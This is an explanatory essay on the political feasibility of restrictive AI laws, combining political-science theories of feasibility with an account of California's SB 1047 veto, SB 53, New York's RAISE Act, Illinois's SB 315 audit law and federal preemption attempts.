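# The political feasibility of AI governance proposals

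## What does political feasibility mean for an AI law?

Political feasibility is the likelihood that a proposal will become law and take effect, given the people who must agree to it, the rules they work under and the time they have. In AI governance, the question comes up mostly with restrictive policy, meaning binding rules that limit or set conditions on what AI developers may build or release. These rules mainly target frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers, campaigners and some of the companies have proposed many such rules, from requiring developers to publish safety plans to halting training altogether. Whether a rule can pass is a separate question from whether it would do any good, since legislatures can pass useless bills and fail to pass sound ones.

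In *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy*, Skodvin (2007) observed that the term often seems self-explanatory, as if politics simply ruled some things out, although governments make unpopular decisions every day. It helps to separate three claims about the feasibility of an AI law. A bill has good *present odds* if the current legislature is likely to pass it. It is *reachable* if it could pass after a change that someone can realistically expect or bring about, such as an election or a cheaper way of testing models. It is *administrable* if an agency could run it with workable definitions and staff it can hire. A licensing bill with no chance this year may be reachable under a new majority, but may then fail because the licensing office cannot find enough people who understand the models.

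Administrability is the easiest of these to forget, since the campaign usually ends when the bill passes. The standard warning is *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's study of a federal development programme in Oakland, California. They attributed the programme's disappointing results to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character" (quoted in *The EDA in Oakland*). Officials had to get numerous approvals from many participants and then maintain the agreements.

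### Hard and soft constraints

Policy analysts were the first to study political feasibility. Dror (1969), in *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, treated it partly as a probability for each policy alternative and partly as an actor's ability to influence policy. Arnold Meltsner's 1972 article on the gap between the desirable and the possible described a more procedural approach. The analyst lists the actors who could help or block a policy, along with their motives, beliefs and resources, identifies where the decision will be made, and then estimates which exchanges would win over enough of those actors.

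Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, calls a proposal feasible if it satisfies every relevant constraint. He defines a constraint as any feature of the environment that can affect the result and that the policymaker does not control (quoted in Skodvin). Political constraints come from limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute its costs and benefits, and the institutional framework. On this account, anyone who claims that Congress will never pass a bill has to say what would stop it, such as a committee chair, a shortage of votes or the president. Majone also complains that people confuse feasibility with political cost. For example, a governor may be able to sign a bill but dislike the political consequences.

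*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) proposed a categorical test for whether an outcome is feasible at all and a comparative test for how feasible it is. An outcome fails the categorical test if a hard constraint rules it out, such as logic, the laws of nature or, for a given period, the absolute limit of a budget. Soft constraints, which are economic, institutional or cultural, make an outcome less likely but not impossible. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) defined both tests in terms of conditional probability. An outcome O is feasible in the categorical sense if P(O | A) > 0 for at least one action A open to some agent. Its degree of feasibility is P(O | A*), where A* is the action that makes O most likely.

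Nearly every AI bill passes a yes-or-no test of feasibility. A ban on training large models, for example, breaks no law of nature. Lawford-Smith concedes that a yes-or-no test weak enough to avoid wrongly excluding proposals rules out very few, and she prefers a test that treats feasibility as a matter of degree.

Her account also makes feasibility relative to an agent. Other people's unwillingness is a soft constraint on what an agent can achieve, but the agent's own unwillingness is not. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, illustrates this with a US senator and a healthcare bill. The senator can raise the bill's chances just by voting for it, even if doing so risks losing the seat. For a campaigner, the senator's reluctance is a real obstacle that takes time and money to overcome. So when a legislator calls an AI bill infeasible, the obstacle may be other people's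 votes or the legislator's own.

The philosopher David Wiens objects that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is misleading. Money, motivation and institutional capacity are all finite, so two goals may each be attainable but not both together. Silva replies that resources belong to particular agents, and that one can assess a single outcome first and combinations afterwards. This answers the objection to the definition, but the problem Wiens describes remains in practice. For example, a coalition with three lobbyists cannot push an audit bill and a liability bill at full strength in the same month.

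*The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) defines feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions", which limits how far one should go in imagining changed conditions. It distinguishes feasible from probable with the example of a woman called Anna at a lake. She will *probably* cross soon if she has a boat she can sail and needs something on the other shore. It is *feasible* for her to cross if she has the boat and is learning to sail. A feasible outcome is therefore one that can be reached, even if its present odds are low. To judge which assumptions are realistic, Jewell and Cherp recommend looking at both comparable past cases and the obstacles specific to the present one.

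### How much a rule restricts

Proposals for AI law differ enormously in what they demand. They form a rough ladder, from the lightest to the heaviest:

| Rung | What it means for a developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Study and guidance | No duty; government pays for research or gives advice | The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute NIST issued in January 2023 |
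| Disclosure | Must publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents | California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 |
| Independent audit | An outside body checks whether it follows its plan or the law | The yearly audits in California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024 |
| Liability | Pays damages in court for harm | The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill of September 2025 on product liability |
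| Licensing | May not train or release a model without prior permission | The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put out in September 2023 |
| Pause or ban | Must stop training or releasing above some level, for a time or for good | The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which sought a six-month halt |

The order is only approximate. Strict liability with heavy damages could hurt a company more than a licence that officials grant freely, and much depends on which models the law covers. An instrument's feasibility also depends on how strict it is. Jewell and Cherp cite work by Jesse Jenkins on carbon pricing, which put the highest price that US businesses and households would tolerate at roughly a hundredth of the social cost of carbon. A carbon price was feasible there, but not at the level economists wanted. An audit rule could easily be similar,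 feasible at one threshold but not at another.

### The path of a bill

In the US Congress, a member introduces a bill and the chamber refers it to a committee. Most bills go no further. The committee's chair largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote, and can decline to act on a bill without giving a reason. A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor, which the majority party's leaders mostly control, and then a majority of votes. The second chamber repeats the process, and both must pass identical text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

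The Senate adds another hurdle. Under a rule dating from 1975, ending debate on most legislation takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can hold up a bill that 59 support. Silva, who is making a philosophical point, describes enactment as a majority in each chamber plus the president, which omits much of the difficulty by leaving out the committees and the 60-vote threshold. In the philosophers' terms, the threshold is a soft constraint, though one that is hard to change, because it is the Senate's own rule and not part of the Constitution. Majorities set it aside for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017, and could do the same for legislation, so anyone counting votes should check that it still holds.

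Sponsors can shorten the path by attaching their text to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence authorisation. They may also face a dispute over preemption, which is whether the federal law should displace state laws. State bills follow much the same route, but they go to a governor at the end, and most state legislatures have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote hurdle.

Bills face different obstacles in other political systems. In the European Union, the Commission, the executive body, proposes nearly all laws. The European Parliament and the Council of national ministers must then agree on one text, and the Council usually needs the support of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the cabinet normally commands a majority in the lower house and sets most of its timetable. A bill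 that the government supports therefore usually passes, and one that it opposes seldom gets a serious vote. The main dispute often takes place within the government, before a bill exists.

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) provides terms for comparing such systems. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart and, where a body decides by simple majority, when its members agree more closely with one another. Counting institutions alone can mislead, because a second chamber with the same preferences as the first adds no further obstacle. Skodvin, drawing on work by Jon Hovi and Bjørn Erik Rasch, notes that a more demanding voting rule creates a stronger bias towards the status quo.

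A bill can be likely to pass each veto point and still be unlikely to become law. Suppose it must survive five stages (committee, floor, the second chamber, the 60-vote threshold, the president) and has a 0.7 chance at each, independently of the others. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If its supporters raise one stage to 0.9, the total rises to about 0.22. The same increase helps proportionally more at a very weak stage. Raising the chance of passing a hostile committee from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the bill's overall chance, whatever its chances at the other stages.

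In practice, the stages a bill must pass are not independent, and this can change its overall chance a lot. Suppose the chance of passing each of five stages is 0.9 under a president who favours the bill and 0.5 under one who opposes it, and the two presidents are equally likely. Each stage still averages 0.7, but the chance of passing all five is about 0.31, compared with 0.17 if the stages were independent. An advocate most needs to know that the chance is 0.59 under the first president and 0.03 under the second, which the average hides.

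Pressman and Wildavsky multiplied probabilities in the same way for the approvals a programme needs after enactment, and their result was so pessimistic that the success of any federal programme seemed paradoxical. *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (Bowen 1982) added conditional probabilities and repeated attempts, and reached a much more hopeful result. Persistence and packaging several approvals together both improve the chances. A bill with a 0.17 chance of passing in each session would have about a 0.6 chance of passing at least once in five sessions if the sessions were independent, but they are not independent if the same chair kills it every time. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities in the original model, and 0.7 is also just a round number. The arithmetic therefore shows how stages combine but does not forecast the fate of any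 actual bill.

### Who pays, and when the moment comes

James Q. Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) helps explain why a committee or 41 senators might want to stop an AI law. It classifies policies by whether their costs and their benefits each fall on a few or on many. When both fall on many, as with safety research funded by general taxes, the result is majoritarian politics. A subsidy for data centres benefits a few at everyone's expense, which is client politics. Making AI companies pay publishers for training data sets one concentrated group against another, which is interest-group politics. A safety law for frontier developers mostly fits the fourth category, in which a handful of companies bear the cost and the public at large becomes a little safer. The companies have good reason to organise and hire lobbyists, while hardly any individual member of the public does. Wilson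 called this entrepreneurial politics because such a law tends to need someone to rally the many people who would benefit.

Opponents of a law have an advantage when its costs are concentrated on them, but they can still lose. Skodvin cites Sjur Kasa's study of Norway's carbon dioxide tax, in which energy-intensive industry on the mainland won an exemption, while the offshore petroleum sector, which mattered far more to the Norwegian economy, had to accept a rising tax burden through the 1990s. Skodvin argues that an aggrieved industry needs allies among decision-makers who can change the result of the vote. By that reasoning, AI companies' ability to block a law depends less on their wealth than on whether their allies include a committee chair or the forty-first senator needed to sustain a filibuster.

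Drafters can also change who bears a law's burden. In *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, Zeckhauser (1981) treated the chance of adoption as depending on who gains, who loses and by how much. He examined ten pieces of environmental legislation for devices that spread the burden, such as phasing a rule in gradually and coupling it with other legislation.

Feasibility also depends on timing. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that run largely independently: problems, where people come to see some condition as a problem; policy, where specialists develop proposals, often for years and sometimes with no particular problem in mind; and politics, which includes elections and shifts in public mood. A policy window is the short period when all three line up, and policy entrepreneurs are the people who join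 them while it is open. A focusing event, such as a sudden and visible accident, may open a window. On this view, it can make sense to draft an AI licensing bill that is very unlikely to pass now, because a window will not stay open long enough to write one.

The Overton window is different from political feasibility. Joseph Overton, of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy in Michigan, used the idea to describe the range of policies that a politician can recommend without seeming too extreme to win or keep office. A proposal can be well within that range and still fail for lack of floor time in the legislature. The range moves, although Overton's colleague Joseph Lehman insisted that lawmakers mostly detect where it is rather than shift it.

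It is therefore risky to treat a proposal's present odds as permanent. Lawford-Smith opens with the abolition of slavery, which someone could once have sincerely doubted was feasible. She also distinguishes what an agent can do now from what it could become able to do. For example, a person who speaks no Portuguese can take a class. If everyone accepts that an AI licensing law is impossible, nobody drafts one or looks for sponsors, and it stays impossible. Jewell and Cherp warn against assessments that rule options out too early.

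Even if a political constraint isn't permanent, it may not loosen in time. In *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2020), Jewell and Cherp expected that falling costs and growing capacities might loosen the political constraints on some climate measures, but thought this was unlikely to happen soon enough to avoid overshooting 1.5°C of warming. An AI law could likewise become feasible and still arrive after the models it was meant to govern. Anyone who claims that such a law is infeasible should therefore give a date and name the constraint, so that others can later check whether the claim was right.

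## Which AI bills become law in the US states?

State legislatures pass many AI laws, but very few of them restrict the companies that train frontier models. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026. At that point, only California and New York had a frontier safety law, and Illinois was days away from becoming the third.

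The share of AI bills that pass depends heavily on which bills are counted, so a pass rate means little without a definition of the bills it covers. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports that 144 of 1,208 AI-related bills became law in 2025, or 12 per cent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Of those 210 bills, 20 had cleared the legislature or become law, a little over 9 per cent. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures of 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. That is almost three times the Future of Privacy Forum's count, though the two categories sound alike.

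*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, sorts 386 bills from 2025 into three themes. Bills on *protection of the individual* cover matters such as AI in health-care decisions, those on *transparency and trust* cover matters such as deepfakes and chatbots, and those on *responsible governance* set up institutions and procedures. By 20 October, 44 of the 114 governance bills (38.6 per cent) had passed, compared with 15.5 per cent of transparency bills and a still lower share of protection bills.

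This doesn't mean that states are keen to govern AI developers. Denford and colleagues suspect that most of the governance bills are routine institution-building about how government runs its own operations, and that hardly anyone objects to them on ideological grounds. Companies have little reason to lobby over a bill that sets rules for a state agency's own use of AI.

The bigger problem is that most of the bills were still pending. On the cut-off date, 64 of the governance bills were active, which leaves only six that had failed. About 80 per cent of the transparency bills were active, so roughly 4.5 per cent had failed. Among bills that had reached an outcome, about 88 per cent of governance bills and 78 per cent of transparency bills had passed. Counting only these bills shrinks the gap between the themes from 23 percentage points to about 10, so most of the headline gap exists because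 governance bills were further along. The label "active" is also doubtful in October, since most legislatures finish their sessions by July. Some of those bills would carry over to 2026, and others had probably died without being voted down.

To find out which states pass AI bills, Denford and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis. A regression estimates the separate effect of each factor, whereas this method looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. They scored every state on six: income per head, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, business environment, the governor's party and how the state votes. They then looked for combinations common to states where bills had not passed, and found four:

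- a weak environment for new businesses (the strongest)
- a workforce with few advanced skills
- high income together with a Democratic-leaning electorate
- a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state (the weakest)

The result for rich Democratic states matters most for frontier AI law because the big AI developers are in one of them, California. Denford and colleagues speculate that strong technology industries in these states persuade legislators to stall bills. That may be right, but none of their six conditions measures lobbying. They also suggest that rich states introduce so many bills that more of them get stuck. If each condition is either high or low, there are 64 possible combinations but only 50 states. Because few bills had either passed or failed, the analysis also had to treat pending and failed bills as a single outcome. It is better evidence on where bills stall than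 on what gets them passed.

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found 181 AI bills between 2018 and August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 27 of them became law. In its regression analysis, states were less likely to adopt AI legislation when unemployment and inflation were higher. States where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers were more likely to adopt it, though this result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The governor's party alone, the legislature's average ideology and adoption by a neighbouring state made no detectable difference.

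Parinandi and colleagues' finding on inflation may reflect other things that changed between 2020 and 2022. They used the national rate, which has only one value per year, so their model can't easily separate inflation from those changes.

When individual legislators voted on bills that protected consumers from AI, Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes. Most Republicans still voted in favour, with a predicted probability of 84 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent for Democrats. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, party made no clear difference. These numbers understate opposition because they cover only bills that reached a floor vote, which leaves out any that a committee chair blocked.

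The 2026 figures suggest that both parties will legislate on AI, depending on the subject. By Brennen's count, 69 per cent of states under full Democratic control and 61 per cent of those under full Republican control had enacted an AI law by 1 July. Rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, passed in six Democratic and eight Republican states. States had enacted 109 AI laws in total, down from 121 at the same point in 2025, and the number of states enacting them had fallen from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal efforts to override state laws may have deterred some states, though he found no simple partisan pattern in which states held back. California, which usually passes many AI laws, was still in session.

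Broad laws did worse than specific ones. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup lobbying group Engine, reported more than 1,500 bills in 45 states and described a shift from cross-sector frameworks to rules for particular products. Colorado, for example, cut back its wide-ranging law on algorithmic discrimination. Frontier safety bills are hard to classify as broad or specific because they cover only a handful of companies but address a wide range of harms.

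### California's veto and second attempt

State law on frontier safety starts with a failure. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some costly modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to:

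- protect it against theft and misuse
- build in the ability to shut it down promptly
- write and publish a safety plan, and name senior staff responsible for following it

The developer could not then have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model.

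If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The California Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Support slipped over the summer as companies campaigned against the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several of California's Democrats in Congress opposed it. Anthropic won some amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. At the end of August the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9,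 according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. An override required two-thirds of each chamber. The bill's 30 votes in the 40-member Senate would have been enough, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short. The Legislature did not attempt one, and it has not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

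Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

- The bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It ignored how people used a model, and would have applied strict standards to basic functions as long as a large system performed them.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

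He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that it might have to act alone. He did not oppose AI laws in general, and signed 18 narrower ones that year, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025).

Newsom then asked a group of academics to study frontier models. Their June 2025 report favoured publishing safety practices, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Wiener rebuilt his next bill, SB 53, around similar ideas. The resulting law requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. It kept SB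 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the bar on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the checks on computing customers. A mid-2025 version still required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so for them the penalty for one violation cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

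Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed it. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, saying that it protected the public while letting the industry thrive.

Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 applies equally well to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue test exempts smaller companies from the main duties, so a small and dangerous model escapes it at least as easily as it would have escaped SB 1047. SB 53 also doesn't depend on how people use a model. The differences were the burden on developers and the existence of an expert report. These probably mattered more to Newsom than the objection he put first in his 2024 veto message, though that message was public and his private reasons may have been different.

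### New York's late amendments

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, began as a much stronger bill than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047's percentage-based penalties would have been for a $100 million model. It passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22.

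Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 rather than veto it, after legislative leaders promised to pass agreed changes early in the next session. This New York custom gives a governor something close to the power to rewrite a bill, because legislators negotiate under the threat of a veto. The agreed changes replaced much of the text with California's, removed the bar on risky releases and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind.

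New York's law kept a few provisions that California's lacks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047, and register with the state every two years. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Sources differ on whether New York's law also requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three state laws, lists no audit requirement for New York. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that New York required a single audit, when a developer first became large enough to fall under the law. The table below follows the law firm's account because it is more detailed.

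### Illinois and the return of the audit

Illinois went further than either state. Representative Daniel Didech had earlier proposed a wider bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, which combined audits of frontier developers with child-protection duties for chatbot providers. The bill that passed, SB 315, covered only frontier developers and was part of a package of eight AI bills. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5, with only Republicans against, and the House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

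Most of SB 315 follows the other two laws, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls all three very similar in scope and substance. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Penalties match New York's, and only the state attorney general can sue.

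The new requirement is a yearly audit, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets the revenue threshold, whichever is later. According to Latham & Watkins, the developer chooses and pays an outside auditor, who must have experience with specialists in frontier safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has departed from it, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

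OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of smaller AI companies, opposed it and focused their objections on the audit. TechNet complained that private auditors would make subjective judgements with no national standard to apply. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in an early draft to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor (Schweikert, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, 2026). Amendments then specified who could be an auditor, what the audit had to cover and how developers could protect their secrets. They also moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. These changes responded to requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI,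 a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing such a law but had been unwilling, because many of them were captive to interests that profit from having no rules. The sponsors also argued that the rules shared by California, New York and Illinois would become a national standard in practice, because they estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the US market for AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, because a company that releases a frontier model nationwide has to comply in those states.

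The table compares the vetoed bill with the three laws.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models or developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
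| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours (came back) | 72 hours (came back) |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | Dropped | No | Yes, from 2028 (came back) |
| No release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped | In the June 2025 version, then dropped | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | Dropped | No | No |
| Checks on large computing customers | Yes | Dropped | No | No |
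| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for a repeat | $1 million | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat |

Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with who audits AI. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because most financial auditors lack the technical knowledge and many AI safety specialists have never run a formal audit. AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct by them. SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. To encourage developers to take part, the original bill would have given those with certified models a defence if someone sued over an injury.

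Legislators later amended both AB 1405 and SB 813, and Newsom had until 30 September 2026 to act on bills that reached him at the end of the session. Anyone relying on either bill will therefore need to check its final text and whether it became law. Illinois requires an audit and leaves the market to supply auditors, whereas the original version of AB 1405 regulated the auditors and that of SB 813 tried to make developers want their approval.

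### Did the bills change, or the politics?

One explanation for this sequence is that sponsors won by asking for less. If so, the same officials should reject a strong bill and accept a weak one when little else has changed, and a bill that restores a dropped duty should be harder to pass. The rival explanation is that companies and the public became more willing to accept regulation. In that case, dropped duties should return over time, former opponents should support them, and majorities should grow.

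California offers the best evidence that narrowing a bill helps it become law. Two bills of very different strength, a year apart, had the same sponsor and went to the same governor, and the Senate passed them by almost the same margin, 30 to 9 and then 29 to 8. New York's legislature also passed a ban on risky releases, with one dissenting vote in the Senate, but the ban was removed in negotiations with Governor Hochul. In both states, legislators were willing to pass the stronger bill, and the governor was the veto point that mattered.

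A change of mood is harder to see in the votes. SB 1047 passed its first chamber 32 to 1, so later bills could hardly win by a larger margin. Lopsided majorities may also be weak evidence of strong support, because legislators who expect the governor to veto or soften a bill can vote for it with little risk.

Illinois is harder for the narrowing account to explain, because the legislature restored the yearly audit and the House still passed the bill unanimously. It is also the best evidence that companies changed their positions, since OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but supported Illinois's SB 315. But the Illinois audit covers much less. SB 1047 would have had auditors check compliance with a law that required reasonable care and prohibited unreasonably risky releases. SB 315 has no such standard, so auditors mostly check whether a developer followed its own plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped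 shape the bill, has said that a company can do everything in its plan, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something dangerous.

OpenAI's support also doesn't show that it would now accept SB 1047. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same spring OpenAI backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would shield frontier developers from liability for mass deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. So a company can want both disclosure rules and protection from lawsuits. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, so the companies did not all take the same position.

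A simpler reason for a developer to support SB 315 is that it was already complying with most of the bill's requirements. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's was coming. Latham & Watkins told clients that SB 315 would require no significant new spending for more than a year. OpenAI's representative told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the company preferred federal rules but was open to states adopting aligned ones, which could set a national direction. On this account, other states can easily copy a law once the first state has done the hard political work of passing it.

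If bills passed mainly because they copied a common text, though, companies should resist any departure from it. Some did, and Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network complained that the audit broke the principle of three states following one framework. But the audit passed anyway, and the two developers with the most obvious stake in it supported it. The case that politics had moved on the audit is therefore fairly good, but it rests on one state, one year and a provision that Anthropic helped to write.

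Narrowing a bill or copying another state's law is not enough to get it passed. In 2026, a handful of states introduced bills resembling the California and New York laws, and by July only Illinois had passed one. Connecticut, which Democrats control, enacted the whistleblower protections but left out the risk assessments, incident reports and audits. We can learn more from these failures than from another success, because the bills were modest and could follow laws already enacted elsewhere. But the failures are also the least studied part of the record, and Brennen's count does not show whether a committee chair, a lobbying campaign or a lack of time stopped each bill.

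The best test of the explanations would be a bill as strong as SB 1047, with a ban on risky releases, reaching a governor after the companies had begun supporting state laws. This has not happened. New York came closest, but its governor had the ban removed. All three laws come from states with a Democratic governor and legislature, so they offer little guidance on what a Republican governor would sign.

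## Why has Congress not passed a law on frontier AI?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. Members of both parties had written bills, but these stopped in committee or in negotiations, often because members disagreed about whether a federal law should displace state laws. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that he had yet to see a serious AI bill come to the House floor. There are therefore no floor votes to show how many members would support a safety law, and President Donald Trump, who says that little regulation is needed, has never had to decide whether to veto one.

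### Three attempts to override the states

The Senate has held one lopsided vote on AI regulation, on whether to stop states from regulating. In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a package of tax and spending measures. They chose that bill because it was moving under budget reconciliation, which avoids the Senate's 60-vote threshold and would let them pass the moratorium without any Democrats. Reconciliation bills may contain only budget measures, so the Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the moratorium, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) treats the vote as one of two defeats in 2025 for efforts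 to preempt state AI laws.

The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. The moratorium also would have blocked state laws without offering federal rules in exchange, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat a bill that offered them.

Preemption of state AI laws failed a second time in the autumn, when the White House and House Republican leaders tried to add it to the annual defence authorisation bill. Members of both parties objected, and the bill that Trump signed on 18 December did not include it.

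Trump had already turned to an executive order that month. A president can't displace state laws by order, since that power belongs to Congress, so the order told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge their laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states that had them. David Sacks, then Trump's main AI adviser, said the administration would spare child-safety laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order could not block states, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

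The agencies carried out only part of the order. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but by about May the Commerce Department's list and related work at two other agencies had stalled. Illinois enacted its audit law two months later. The threat did not remove any state law, but it may have discouraged less determined states, as Brennen suspected.

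### One national standard or many

Supporters of preemption argue that a patchwork of state laws raises compliance costs and slows American companies in competing with China. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this case at a May 2026 discussion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Another argument is that the federal government has specialists in weapons and cyberattacks that no state attorney general can match. Because developers release the same model nationwide, one state's legislature can also end up setting rules for people who never elected it.

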